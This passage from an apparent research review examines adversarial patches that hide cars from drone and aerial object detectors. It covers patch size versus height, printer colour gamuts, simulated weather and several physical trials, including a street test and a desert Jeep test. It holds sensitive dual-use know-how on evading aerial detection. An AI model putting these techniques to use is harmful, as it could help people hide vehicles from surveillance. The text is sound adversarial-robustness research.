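In the digital test, computing the patch over many heights seems to keep it effective as height increases. Its success against YOLOv3 fell only slightly with height, and its success against YOLOv5 rose. The detectors could still find unpatched objects from high up, missing fewer than 3% in every height group. But the printed patch lost most of its effect above 80 metres.

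Poor colour reproduction would weaken a printed patch at every height, so it cannot explain this decline on its own. Digital tests also leave out motion blur from the drone and the extra air between the camera and the patch at greater heights, so they can greatly overstate how well a patch works from high up.

The choice of loss also affects the heights at which a patch works best. In the same digital test against YOLOv3, the effectiveness of a patch that only lowered objectness fell from 97% to 64% as height increased, while that of a patch made with Lu and colleagues' method for aircraft rose from 40% to 82%. An attacker could therefore choose a method to suit the expected height, but these results do not show that this would work with printed patches.

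Samridha Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, also designed patches for drone images, using VisDrone and attacking a small and a large version of YOLOv5. During optimisation, they varied the patch's angle and colours much as Du and colleagues had, but scaled it to 30% of each object's bounding box. Sandesh Shrestha, who led the simulated-city study, is a different researcher.

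The patch reduced the small detector's mean average precision on cars from 87% to 27%, while random noise reduced it only to 70%. The patch also hid 78% of the cars that the detector had found without it. The success rate was only 41% when the patch covered 20% of the box.

These results provide little evidence of how well patches work from great heights. Samridha Shrestha and colleagues removed every object that filled less than 0.05% of the image, or about 200 pixels at the 640-by-640-pixel size they used, so that each remaining object had room for a patch. The test therefore left out the small objects on which patches would probably work least well. The researchers also do not report success by height.

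They also accounted for camera angle only in part. The software rotated and resized the patch but did not foreshorten it to match a roof seen at an angle. This made the patch easier to see in VisDrone's slanted views than a real one would be, so success at those angles is probably too high. They did not print the patch and left physical tests for later work.

*URAdv* (2025) takes another approach, nesting several patches so that the attack keeps working as the drone changes height. In principle, a coarse outer design could work from far away and a finer inner one from close up. The two would still have to share the same surface, and from far away the inner design would blur into a colour that has to suit the outer one. *URAdv* reports an average success rate of 82% in white-box tests, but an average can hide a sharp drop at the greatest heights.

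### Coarser patterns and their cost

Fine detail disappears with height, so an attacker can leave it out of the patch. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) presents a method that favours broad, slowly varying patterns and simulates motion blur during optimisation. It reports a 19.2% gain in success under motion blur. Coarse patterns suit this problem because motion blur, like height, mainly removes fine detail. A drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 6 cm during a 1/250-second exposure, which is about the width of ground that one pixel of the simulated camera covers from 40 metres.

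A coarse pattern gives the optimisation fewer ways to fool the detector. Moderate smoothing made Woo and Lee's strips more effective, but heavy smoothing weakened them again. Sandesh Shrestha and colleagues found that all their printability limits together, including those on colour and layout, reduced the success of a 1.2-metre-wide patch against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

That comparison does not show how much of the loss came from coarseness alone. In a shorter optimisation run, patches that were only blurred and smoothed did better than unrestricted ones, perhaps because they had fewer values to adjust. The advantage did not appear in longer runs, and the team did not treat it as a finding.

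Making the patch larger is a more direct remedy. In the same study, an unrestricted patch succeeded in 26.5% of views when it was 2 metres wide and 4.2% when it was 1.2 metres wide, although the two runs may have differed in other settings. But each time the height doubles, the patch must be twice as wide, with four times the area, to cover the same number of pixels. A 1-metre patch that works from 30 metres would have to be 4 metres wide, more than twice the width of a car, to cover as many pixels from 120 metres.

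## Printing, sunlight, shadow and weather

A printed patch never looks exactly like its digital file. The printer replaces some of the colours, and the paper, light, air and camera alter the patch's appearance further. Yuan and Zhang list printing, camera capture, changing light and sensor noise among the conditions under which a physical patch must still work. Researchers have measured how one printer changes a patch's colours, but nearly everything known about how weather and time of day affect patches seen from above comes from simulation.

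### From the file to the sensor

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models*, trace the path of the light. It travels from a source to an object, whose material determines how much of it scatters, and then to a camera, whose sensor turns it into an electrical signal. For one colour channel and one point on a patch, the light that reaches the camera is roughly

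light at the camera = t × (E × R + G) + (1 − t) × A

R is the share of light that the printed colour reflects, and only this term depends on the pattern. E is the light falling on the patch, and G is glare, light that bounces off the surface without taking on the ink's colour. A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the share of light that gets through the air. The camera then scales everything by its exposure, adjusts the colour balance and adds noise.

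Some of these changes do more harm than others. Halving E makes every colour half as bright, and a camera with automatic exposure can undo most of that. Glare and haze add the same amount of light to dark and bright colours, which reduces the contrast between them. Printing changes R, so no camera setting can restore the original pattern.

Attackers usually prepare for these effects by applying random colour changes during optimisation. Du and colleagues shifted brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, and added noise of up to 0.1. These changes apply equally to all colours, but printers distort some colours more than others. A printer reproduces a dull brown fairly well but turns a vivid green into a much duller one.

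### Measuring one printer

A printer's gamut is the set of colours it can reproduce on a given material. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, the printing software substitutes one from the gamut's edge. Most patch studies only discourage such colours, through the non-printability term in the loss, and rarely check the list of printable colours against the printer they use.

In a September 2026 study, Sandesh Shrestha and colleagues measured the printer's gamut, the range of colours it could produce, then confined the optimisation to it. They printed a chart of 216 colours using the printer and material they planned to use for the patch, and scanned it. Software straightened the scan using four machine-readable markers in the corners of the chart. The team then compared each scanned colour with the colour they had asked for.

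They made the comparison in CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances look roughly equally large to people. It describes a colour by its lightness L\*, its position a\* between green and red, and its position b\* between blue and yellow. Colourfulness, or chroma, is the distance from grey:

C\* = √(a\*² + b\*²)

The average chroma of the 216 colours fell by about 46%, from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 on the print. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just visible. For one colour in twenty, the difference was 24.9 or more.

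These figures apply to one printer and one material under a scanner's even light. They do not show how the same print appears in drone images taken in sunlight.

Shrestha and colleagues believe they are the first to measure their printer's gamut and impose it during optimisation. In a similar approach, *DOEPatch* (2023), which attacks person detectors with printed T-shirts, took the list of printable colours for its non-printability score from phone photographs of printed colours. Shrestha and colleagues' software instead replaces every colour with one from the measured set.

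*TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, does not restrict the patch's colours. It uses a photograph of a printed colour board to estimate how each digital colour will look in print, and applies that change to the patch before every test during optimisation. If the optimiser selects a vivid green, for example, the patch is tested with the duller green that the camera will record. The photograph also captures the effects of the camera and of the light at the time, so the calibration may not hold on another day.

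### Optimising within the printer's colours

Shrestha and colleagues tested the expectation that a patch restricted to dull colours would be weaker. They compared their three patches in the printer's colours with three in colours spaced evenly over the full digital range. The two sets shared all 17 recorded settings and differed only in their colours.

The table gives the average attack success rates. Differences were calculated before rounding, and a difference is marked as clear if all three patches of one kind did better than all three of the other. CLIPSeg segments whatever a text prompt describes, while the six models above it were trained on a fixed list of classes.

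| Model | Evenly spaced colours | Printer's colours | Difference | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | yes |
| FCN-R50 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | no |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | no |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | no |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | yes |
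| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | yes |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | no |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | no |
| FCOS (detector) | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | yes |

Restricting the patch to the printer's colours raised success on three of the six fixed-class segmentation models. It lowered success on two of the four detectors and on CLIPSeg with both prompts. The ranges for Faster R-CNN also did not overlap, but the gap was only 0.0004, and the team treats that result as unresolved.

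With only three runs of each kind, a clear result would turn up one time in ten even if the choice of colours made no difference to a model. About one of the twelve rows should therefore be clear by chance, but seven are, which suggests that the colours do matter. However, the same six patches produced all twelve rows, so the rows are not independent.

The practical effect on hiding vehicles from detectors is small in either direction. The largest clear change was 18 vehicles in 1,000, on YOLOv8n, while an ordinary marking of the same size hid 37.

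The comparison also leaves out printing. In the simulation, the patch with evenly spaced colours kept colours that the printer cannot produce, with a median distance of 8.0 from the nearest printable colour. It would look different on paper and might work less well. The team printed only the patch in the printer's colours, so the results don't show which patch would work better for an attacker after printing.

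### Why the palette matters

Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that a limited palette helped because printable colours are duller and fewer, so less of the optimisation would be wasted on vivid fine detail that a camera could not record from the air. To test this, they optimised 11 more patches against SegFormer-B0, changing only the palette.

The starting point was eight colours that summarised the printer's gamut. One group of palettes kept the hues and lightness of those eight but made them duller or more vivid. A second group used between 3 and 32 colours from the chart and kept chroma roughly constant. A third group gave each colour a random hue but kept the number of colours, their lightness and their intended chroma.

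| Palette | Number of colours | Average chroma | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer's colours | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Same hues, duller | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
| Same hues, more vivid | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Same hues, most vivid | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| From the chart | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| From the chart | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| From the chart | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| From the chart | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
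| Random hues, A | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
| Random hues, B | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
| Random hues, C | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

Dullness does not explain the advantage of the printer's colours. The patch in the most vivid palette worked almost as well as the one in the printer's colours, even though that palette was about as colourful as the evenly spaced one. Very dull colours did reduce success, which fits Adhikari and colleagues' finding that muting an aircraft patch's colours made it much weaker. Success also showed no trend with the number of colours.

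The random palettes produced the widest spread, from 0.035 to 0.136. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the choice of hues matters more than the number of colours or their vividness, but they do not explain why. The three random palettes do not match exactly in chroma, because the software clipped some colours that a screen cannot show. This mismatch cannot explain the spread, since the dullest palette was the most successful.

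However, the conclusion depends heavily on palette A. Without it, the two remaining random palettes lie within the range of the others. The team optimised each palette only once and estimate that differences below about 0.04 could be due to chance. A failed optimisation could also give a very low figure, as happened in the same study with a patch against UPerNet-Swin-T. Repeating the run for palette A would show whether its hues were at fault. Even if they were, the finding would apply to only one segmentation model, and the results for detectors suggest that colours that work well against one model can work poorly against another.

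### Matching the patch to the light in the scene

Even with perfect printing, a patch pasted into a photograph by software may not match the light in the scene. The photograph may show a hazy afternoon with warm light, while the patch has the clean colours of a computer file, so the optimiser works on an image that no camera would record. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* that this mismatch can misdirect the optimisation, and that random colour changes and printable palettes do not address it.

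To address this, they trained a second neural network to adjust the colours of the pasted patch to match its surroundings. They used DOTA images and colour lookup tables, which photo software uses to change a picture's tone, so nobody had to label examples by hand. At every step of the optimisation, this network recolours the patch before the detector processes it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four detectors that draw rotated boxes, using six scenes built in the 3D graphics program Blender. Blender rendered the patch as part of each scene, under the scene's own light, which is a harder test than pasting the patch onto an image. They report that the method works. Rendering allows exact control over the light, but the tests did not include printing the patch or photographing it with a real camera.

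Tests on road signs show that pasting a patch onto an image without adjusting it to the scene can overstate how well the patch works. Peng and colleagues describe REAP, a benchmark of 14,651 images of signs, in which software fits each patch to the sign's position, the camera angle and the lighting. Existing patch attacks performed poorly on it. The benchmark adjusts geometry and lighting together, so it does not show how much of the loss is due to lighting.

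### Simulated weather

Du and colleagues also tried to prepare their patches for bad weather. During optimisation, they used a software tool called Automold to change the brightness of the sun and add snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves to the training images. Woo and Lee followed the same plan and describe the steps in detail. Their software pastes the patch into the image and then picks one of seven options at random, each with the same probability:

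- Brightening multiplies the lightness of the image by a factor between 1 and 2.
- Darkening multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1.
- Snow makes every pixel below a random lightness limit 2.5 times as light.
- Rain adds slanted grey streaks, blurs the image and darkens it by 30%.
- Fog adds translucent white circles and blurs the image.
- Autumn shifts the hue of selected small blocks towards autumn colours.
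- The last option leaves the image unchanged.

Several of these are crude imitations of weather in aerial images. Automold was written for road scenes, where falling rain appears as streaks, but drops appear nearly end-on to a camera pointing straight down. The simulated snow doesn't settle on the car or the patch, and it can reverse the pattern's contrast. With a limit of 150 on a scale of 255, a dark blotch with a lightness of 70 rises to 175, while a lighter one at 160 stays the same and becomes the darker of the two. Darkening by a factor near zero turns the whole image black, so the detector can find nothing in it and the image is useless for optimising the patch.

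Du and colleagues found that training their roof patches for weather made them weaker. The table shows the average percentage drop in the patched cars' objectness scores.

| Scene and test images | Trained without weather | Trained with weather |
|---|---|---|
| Street, ordinary images | 0.712 | 0.602 |
| Street, simulated weather | 0.615 | 0.558 |
| Car park, ordinary images | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Car park, simulated weather | 0.768 | 0.693 |

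Du and colleagues found that patches trained without simulated weather were stronger than those trained with it, even on test images with simulated weather. They reached the same conclusion using average precision. The weather-trained patches also looked dimmer. Because of these results, the team printed only patches trained without weather, so their physical trial did not test whether weather training would have helped outdoors.

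Woo and Lee also conclude that weather training is unnecessary and may do harm. A stronger patch gives a lower mean average precision and a higher objectness loss. Their objectness figures support this conclusion, but their mean average precision figures suggest the opposite.

| Layout and test images | mAP, without weather training | mAP, with | Objectness loss, without | Objectness loss, with |
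|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, ordinary | 6.0% | 4.1% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| Roof, simulated weather | 7.1% | 6.4% | 64.1% | 54.4% |
| Three strips, ordinary | 7.5% | 4.9% | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Three strips, simulated weather | 9.5% | 6.6% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Two strips, ordinary | 10.9% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Two strips, simulated weather | 13.5% | 12.3% | 62.4% | 59.4% |

In all six comparisons, the weather-trained patches reduced the detector's mean average precision more but its objectness scores less. Woo and Lee suggest that widely varying weather pulls the optimisation in conflicting directions, and that fog and rain partly hide the patch during training. These effects would explain a weaker patch, but not the larger drop in precision.

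The two measures can disagree because average precision also falls when false boxes receive higher confidence scores than the cars. The weather-trained patches may cause more false boxes, or lower more cars' scores below those of existing false boxes. Woo and Lee do not report the number of false boxes or the share of cars missed at a fixed threshold. Either figure would help settle which patch hides cars better.

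The six comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they involve only three pairs of patches, each tested on two sets of images. For the roof patch on the street, the two studies' results agree on objectness but not on average precision, although both studies apparently used the same footage, detector design and loss. Variation between optimisation runs could explain some of this disagreement.

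In Woo and Lee's test, simulated weather also cut the detector's mean average precision on unpatched cars, from 56.2% to 34.2%. An operator flying in such conditions would miss many cars even without patches, so a patch would have fewer detections to suppress.

A more physically realistic simulation might give a different result. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) describes camouflage for a whole vehicle, computed by simulating illumination, surface reflection and atmospheric scattering. It reports a success rate of 84.5% over time and better results than earlier methods in both digital and physical tests. But the method also trains on many distances and covers the entire vehicle, and the overall figures do not show how much the simulated scattering contributes.

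### Sunlight, shadows, glare and haze

In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated city, lighting affected the attack's success much less than height did. The patch in the printer's colours succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 17.4% of morning views, 11.8% of midday views and 10.8% of evening views.

Even this modest difference is hard to attribute to the light. The sun is usually low in both the morning and the evening, yet those two had the highest and the lowest rates. The results combine all heights and camera angles, and the morning views may have included more of the favourable ones. Repeating the optimisation with the same settings changed the overall rate by almost as much.

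Saukh, of Graz University of Technology, reports that the success of physical patches against YOLO at ground level depended notably on brightness and hue. Du and colleagues made the only direct measurements of how sunlight affects overhead patches. They filmed printed patches on the roofs of parked cars in sun and in shade, and found them no weaker in the shade.

When a car stands entirely in shade, less light falls on all parts of the patch and the ratios between its colours stay the same. A shadow whose edge crosses the patch is more disruptive. In even light, a blotch that reflects 60% of the light is three times as bright as one that reflects 20%. If the shadow of a lamp post cuts the light on the first blotch to a fifth, it becomes darker than the second, and the pattern gains a sharp edge that the attacker did not design. Woo and Lee acknowledge that they did not test moving shadows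 or patches partly covered by trees and buildings. No one appears to have measured the effect of cast shadows on a printed patch seen from the air.

Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert on a bright day. Sunlight glared off the Jeep and other shiny surfaces, the Jeep raised dust as it drove, and trees sometimes hid part of it. The team notes that these conditions distorted the patch's pixel values and also made the Jeep harder to detect. They did not measure the effects of glare or dust, or compare footage with and without glare, so the trial cannot show how much glare contributed to the patches' failure.

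A flat, glossy patch lying horizontally reflects the sun like a mirror, so a camera looking straight down catches the reflection only when the sun is almost directly overhead. A camera tilted 45 degrees catches it when the sun is 45 degrees high on the opposite side. Attackers usually design patches for near-nadir views, which are mostly free of direct glare, although a wrinkled sheet or a curved roof can reflect the sun at other angles. A matt print reduces glare further.

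Haze depends on how much air lies between the patch and the camera. Meteorologists often define visibility V as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, which gives the share of light that crosses a distance d:

t = 0.02^(d / V)

With a visibility of 10 kilometres, about 95% of the contrast between the patch's colours remains at a distance of 120 metres, and 99% at 30 metres. At a visibility of 1 kilometre, the upper limit for fog, the figures are 63% and 89%. Ordinary haze is therefore too weak to explain why Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' printed patch lost most of its effect above 80 metres. Satellite images lose more contrast because the light passes through the whole atmosphere, but no one appears to have photographed a printed hiding patch from orbit.

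## Trials with printed patches

The two best-documented trials of printed patches on real vehicles had opposite results. Du and colleagues lowered a detector's scores for three cars by between a quarter and four-fifths. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the desert and found no frame in which their patches worked. The trials differed in many ways, so both results can be right. Several smaller tests used toy vehicles or model aircraft.

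### Three cars in a street and a car park

Du and colleagues printed their patches on coated paper and fixed them to the roofs of three cars, which they call Grey, White and Blue. They filmed the cars from heights of 40 and 60 metres, in the street and car park whose images they had used to compute the patches. In the street they also laid the three-strip design on the ground around two of the cars. They tracked each car through the video and recorded the detector's objectness score for it in every frame.

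The table gives the objectness score ratio (OSR) for each recording. A lower ratio means a stronger patch.

| Place | Car | Patch | Light | Motion | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.343 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.251 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.255 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Ground strips | Sun | Parked | 0.429 |
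| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.286 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.285 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.197 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Ground strips | Sun | Parked | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.509 |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.208 |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.746 |

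The team reports reductions of 25% to 85% in the text. The table supports the 25% figure, but its lowest ratio, 0.197, corresponds to a reduction of about 80%. The ratios are means, so the 85% may come from a single recording.

On the street, the roof patches worked on both cars, in sun and in shade. Driving somewhat weakened the patch on the Grey car but made no difference to the one on the White car. In the car park, the same two cars kept two to three times as much of their scores as on the street. The greater height may be one reason, but the patch and surroundings also differed. The Blue car had the best result in the car park, but it was the only car in the shade, and its scores were visibly lower than the others' even without a patch. It is therefore unclear whether the shade, the car or the patch made the difference.

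The digital tests predicted some of these results much better than others. The next table converts the digital results into the share of the score that remained, so they can be compared with the printed ones. The comparison is rough because the digital figures average each car's loss, while the printed figures divide one average by another.

| Design | Digital, random pattern | Digital, optimised pattern | Printed, optimised pattern |
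|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Ground strips, street | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Roof, car park | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

On the street, the printed roof patches did about as well as the digital ones. The ground strips had been more effective than the roof patches in the digital test, but they lost much of their effect in print and became the weaker design. In the car park, the digital roof patches had been very effective, but two of the three printed ones were weak. One possible reason is that neighbouring patches added to the effect for every car in the digital test but not in the printed one.

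The trial had no printed controls. In the digital tests, random patterns left 0.49 of the score in the car park and 0.78 with ground strips. The printed results for the Grey and White cars in the car park (0.51 and 0.75) are no better than this, and the result for the strips around the White car (0.75) is only slightly better. A printed random pattern might have worked as well in these three cases. The street roof patches are the strongest evidence that a printed pattern can matter, since their ratios are far below the 0.71 that a random pattern left.

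The unpatched footage of the street is also short, at 526 frames (21 seconds), compared with 4,699 frames of patched cars. It was the baseline for all eight street results, although the light and motion varied between them. Some of the ratios may therefore compare a patched car in one light with an unpatched car in another.

A score ratio gives an upper limit on how often the detector found the car, but not the exact rate. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a car with an average score of m can score at least 0.5 in no more than m / 0.5 of the frames. For the White car in the shade, m is at most 0.197, so the detector found the car in at most 39% of frames, and possibly far fewer.

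The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the weakest roof patch. Suppose the White car in the car park averaged 0.9 without a patch. With it, the average would be 0.67, and the car must have scored at least 0.5 in a third of the frames or more:

smallest possible share = (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.34

The pictures Du and colleagues chose to illustrate the strips show a stronger effect than the strips had on average. In them, a car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, a ratio of 0.32, while the average ratios for the two cars with strips were 0.43 and 0.75.

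### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wanted to test patches under harder conditions. They hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, all but one in 1080p. It flew mostly at 400 feet (122 metres), though in some sequences it climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep.

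The researchers attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on the everyday photographs in COCO. The other three were trained further, one on satellite images from xView, one on aerial images from COWC, and one on drone images of a military truck in the Californian desert. For each version, the researchers computed a small patch of 160 by 160 pixels and a large one of 320 by 320.

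The table shows the detectors' mean average precision, on the strict COCO scale, after software pasted these patches into test images.

| Further training | No patch | Small, random | Small, optimised | Large, random | Large, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| xView | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COWC | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Military truck | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

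The version without further training found almost nothing from above, which left few detections for a patch to suppress. The xView version also performed poorly. The xView competition's organisers published a baseline detector that scored about 0.22. Only the COWC and military-truck versions allow a fair digital test of a patch, and optimised patterns impaired detection far more than random ones in both.

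For the physical trial, the team printed two patches on matte sheets four feet (1.2 metres) square. They also made smaller prints on office paper, poster paper and fabric paper. They fixed patches to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran all four detectors on every image with a printed patch.

None of the printed patches worked. In the frames shown in the paper, the xView version still draws a box on the patched Jeep and no false boxes on the patch. It labels the Jeep a haul truck in one frame, a truck in another and a building in a close-up. The paper's opening summary calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". Its conclusion is more cautious, saying that such attacks may be harder to carry out than earlier research suggested, without claiming that no printed patch could ever work.

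They did not report how often each detector found the bare Jeep in the desert, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the trial. This matters most for the military-truck version, which had only one object class, a different vehicle. If it rarely detected the Jeep without patches, its results are weak evidence of the patches' effect. The frames with the xView version are more informative because the detector still drew a box around the Jeep.

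To find out what had gone wrong, the team photographed prints from close up with mobile phones. The xView version drew many false boxes on the prints but none on a photograph of a plain white wall, so the printed pattern had kept at least some of its effect. But in a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, it drew no false boxes on the patches.

The patches also worked when software pasted them into the desert footage, so the desert scenery alone did not defeat them. In a further digital test, the researchers shrank either the patch or the background, and a reduction to 89.5% of the original size was enough to remove the effect completely. They suspect that sensitivity to size was the main reason for the failure.

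### Why the results differ

The printed sheets in the two trials were of similar size, so the amount of paper cannot explain the difference. Nearly everything else differed.

| | Street and car park | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to compute the patch | The same two places | xView, COWC and military-truck images |
| Height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Roof patch | 1.19 × 0.84 m | 1.22 × 1.22 m |
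| Patch size during optimisation | Close to its true size in the scene | 160 or 320 pixels |
| Random changes during optimisation | Size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise | Size only, for one patch of eight |
| Goal of the loss | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's whole training loss |
| Measure of success | Change in average score | Visible change in the boxes |

The most convincing explanation for the desert result is that the printed patch was far smaller than the pattern that had disturbed the detector in digital tests. At 30 cm per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide in an xView image covers a square of ground 48 metres wide. The team printed it 1.2 metres wide, one-fortieth of that width.

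From 400 feet, a 1080p camera with an 84-degree field of view, like that of the simulated camera in Shrestha and colleagues' study, would show a four-foot sheet about 11 pixels wide. The attackers had optimised the patch at 160 or 320 pixels. For the sheet to span 160 pixels, the drone would have had to fly about 8 metres above the Jeep.

If a 10% change in size can disable the patch, a fifteenfold change would almost certainly do so. Varying one patch between half and double its size during optimisation did not help because its size varied over a much wider range in the desert.

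The digital check on the desert footage does not rule this explanation out. If the team pasted the patch at its original size of at least 160 pixels, then from 400 feet, with the same assumed camera, it would have covered a square of ground about 18 metres wide, which is far bigger than the Jeep.

Du and colleagues avoided the problem by optimising the patch close to its true size in the scene. They knew the location, camera height and detector in advance, and kept all three the same in their tests. Their patches would probably have failed too if filmed from twice the height.

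Even a well-matched patch might have worked poorly in the desert. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed one pattern for heights from 25 to 120 metres, but the printed version lost most of its effect above 80 metres. Glare, dust and slanted views may also have contributed to the failure in the desert, but the phone test suggests that printing alone did not cause it.

The choice of loss also made success less likely, because it produced decoys, which are poor at hiding the car underneath. Hartnett and colleagues put them on the Jeep's roof anyway so that it could carry them past many backgrounds. In the street and car park trials, the attackers had optimised the pattern to hide cars.

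The two teams also looked for different things. A fall in a car's score from 0.95 to 0.70 counts as an effect in a table of score ratios, but the detector still draws the box, so somebody looking through frames would see no change. This may have happened with the White car in the car park. But it cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the roof patches on the street cut the average score to roughly a third of its normal value or less, and anyone watching the boxes would have seen them disappear in many frames.

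The desert trial is good evidence that a patch computed on a public dataset does not work when printed at whatever size is convenient, but it is only weak evidence of what a careful attacker could achieve. The street trial shows that a printed roof patch can work against a known detector from a known height. Neither trial tested a patch computed for a real car at its true size and then filmed from 120 metres.

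### One set of measurements in two papers

The physical results in Woo and Lee (2026) appear to come from the trial by Du and colleagues, not a second successful trial. They cover patches on coated paper, cars in grey, white and blue, a street filmed from 40 metres and a car park filmed from 60. Woo and Lee credit the table of results to Du and colleagues in its caption, and all eleven score ratios match the earlier ones.

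The frame counts also match. Woo and Lee report 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park, which are the sums of the patched and unpatched frames in the earlier trial (4,699 + 526 and 1,084 + 1,042). Their digital patches were new, but they compared them with printed results from patches that another team had computed five years earlier.

The double publication has affected how other researchers count the evidence. Shrestha and colleagues describe the desert trial and Woo and Lee's paper as two independent studies that point to a gap between digital and physical success. In the same paper, they cite Du and colleagues as showing that the attack carries over to the physical world, so they use the same eleven measurements as evidence both for and against physical transfer.

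Both readings are partly right, because the patches worked in print but most worked less well than on screen. Any count of the separate trials supporting either conclusion should include these measurements only once.

Woo and Lee suggest that the ground strips were weak because small placement errors, a change of viewpoint or a partly hidden strip would disrupt the arrangement of strips and car, whereas a roof patch keeps its position on the car. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by moving the strips in a controlled way. Blurring would also harm such narrow strips more than a roof patch.

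### Die-cast vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues tested a printed patch on toy-scale vehicles. If an object's size and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor, it covers as many pixels as before. For example, a 1:24 model photographed from 1.25 metres covers as many pixels as the real vehicle would from 30 metres.

The team printed the patch in their printer's own colours, placed it on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs from almost directly above, under three kinds of lighting. Each pair shows the same vehicle from the same position with and without the patch. Light, angle and exposure hardly differ within a pair, so the comparison is better than one between two separate videos.

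The researchers had planned to work out the camera's position from a frame of printed markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they used the known length of each model to calculate the distance instead. The results correspond to heights of 11.6 to 49 metres for a full-size vehicle. Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the range of heights in the simulation, which began at 19 metres.

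The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs, with and without the patch. If the pairs are independent, the upper limit on the patch's true success rate is 13.3%.

The patch succeeded once, in one of the three pairs taken below the simulated heights, where the vehicle's score dropped from 0.570 to 0.356. The researchers reported this pair but excluded it from their count because of its height. A modest drop was enough because the vehicle scored only just above the detection threshold of 0.5 without the patch, whereas it scored at least 0.95 in most of the photographs. Counting all 23 pairs in which the detector found the bare vehicle would give one success, or 4%, with an upper limit of about 19%.

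Zero successes in 21 pairs is close to what one would expect even if printing did the patch no harm. In the simulation, the same patch made RetinaNet miss 5.1% of the vehicles. At that rate, the chance of seeing no success in 21 independent pairs is

(1 − 0.051)^21 = 0.33

Shrestha and colleagues compare their result with a higher simulated rate of 12.1% for near-vertical views. That figure is hard to reconcile with their report that no detector's success rate exceeded 11% at any camera angle. Even at 12.1%, a test of this size would have a 7% chance of producing no successes. Treating each of the seven camera positions as one observation raises that chance to 41%, and the chance at the lower simulated rate to 69%.

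The patch lowered the vehicle's score by only 0.024 on average, and nearly all of that came from one camera position, where the score fell by 0.150. At the other six positions, the average change was at most about 0.011. The researchers treat the larger drop as an anomaly.

A test would need an estimated total of about a hundred pairs to distinguish a 12% success rate from zero. It should also place the patch on the surface it was designed for. In this test, the patch lay on the cargo bed of a pickup, although the attackers had optimised it for a roof.

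The team had also hoped to test a segmentation model but could not, because the model outlined the bare toy accurately enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs. It hardly recognised the toy from the closest positions. The toys may have looked too large in the frame or too unlike the rendered vehicles on which the model had trained. A toy can match a real vehicle's size in the image but differ from it in shine, materials and surroundings, and some models are evidently sensitive to those differences.

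### Model aircraft

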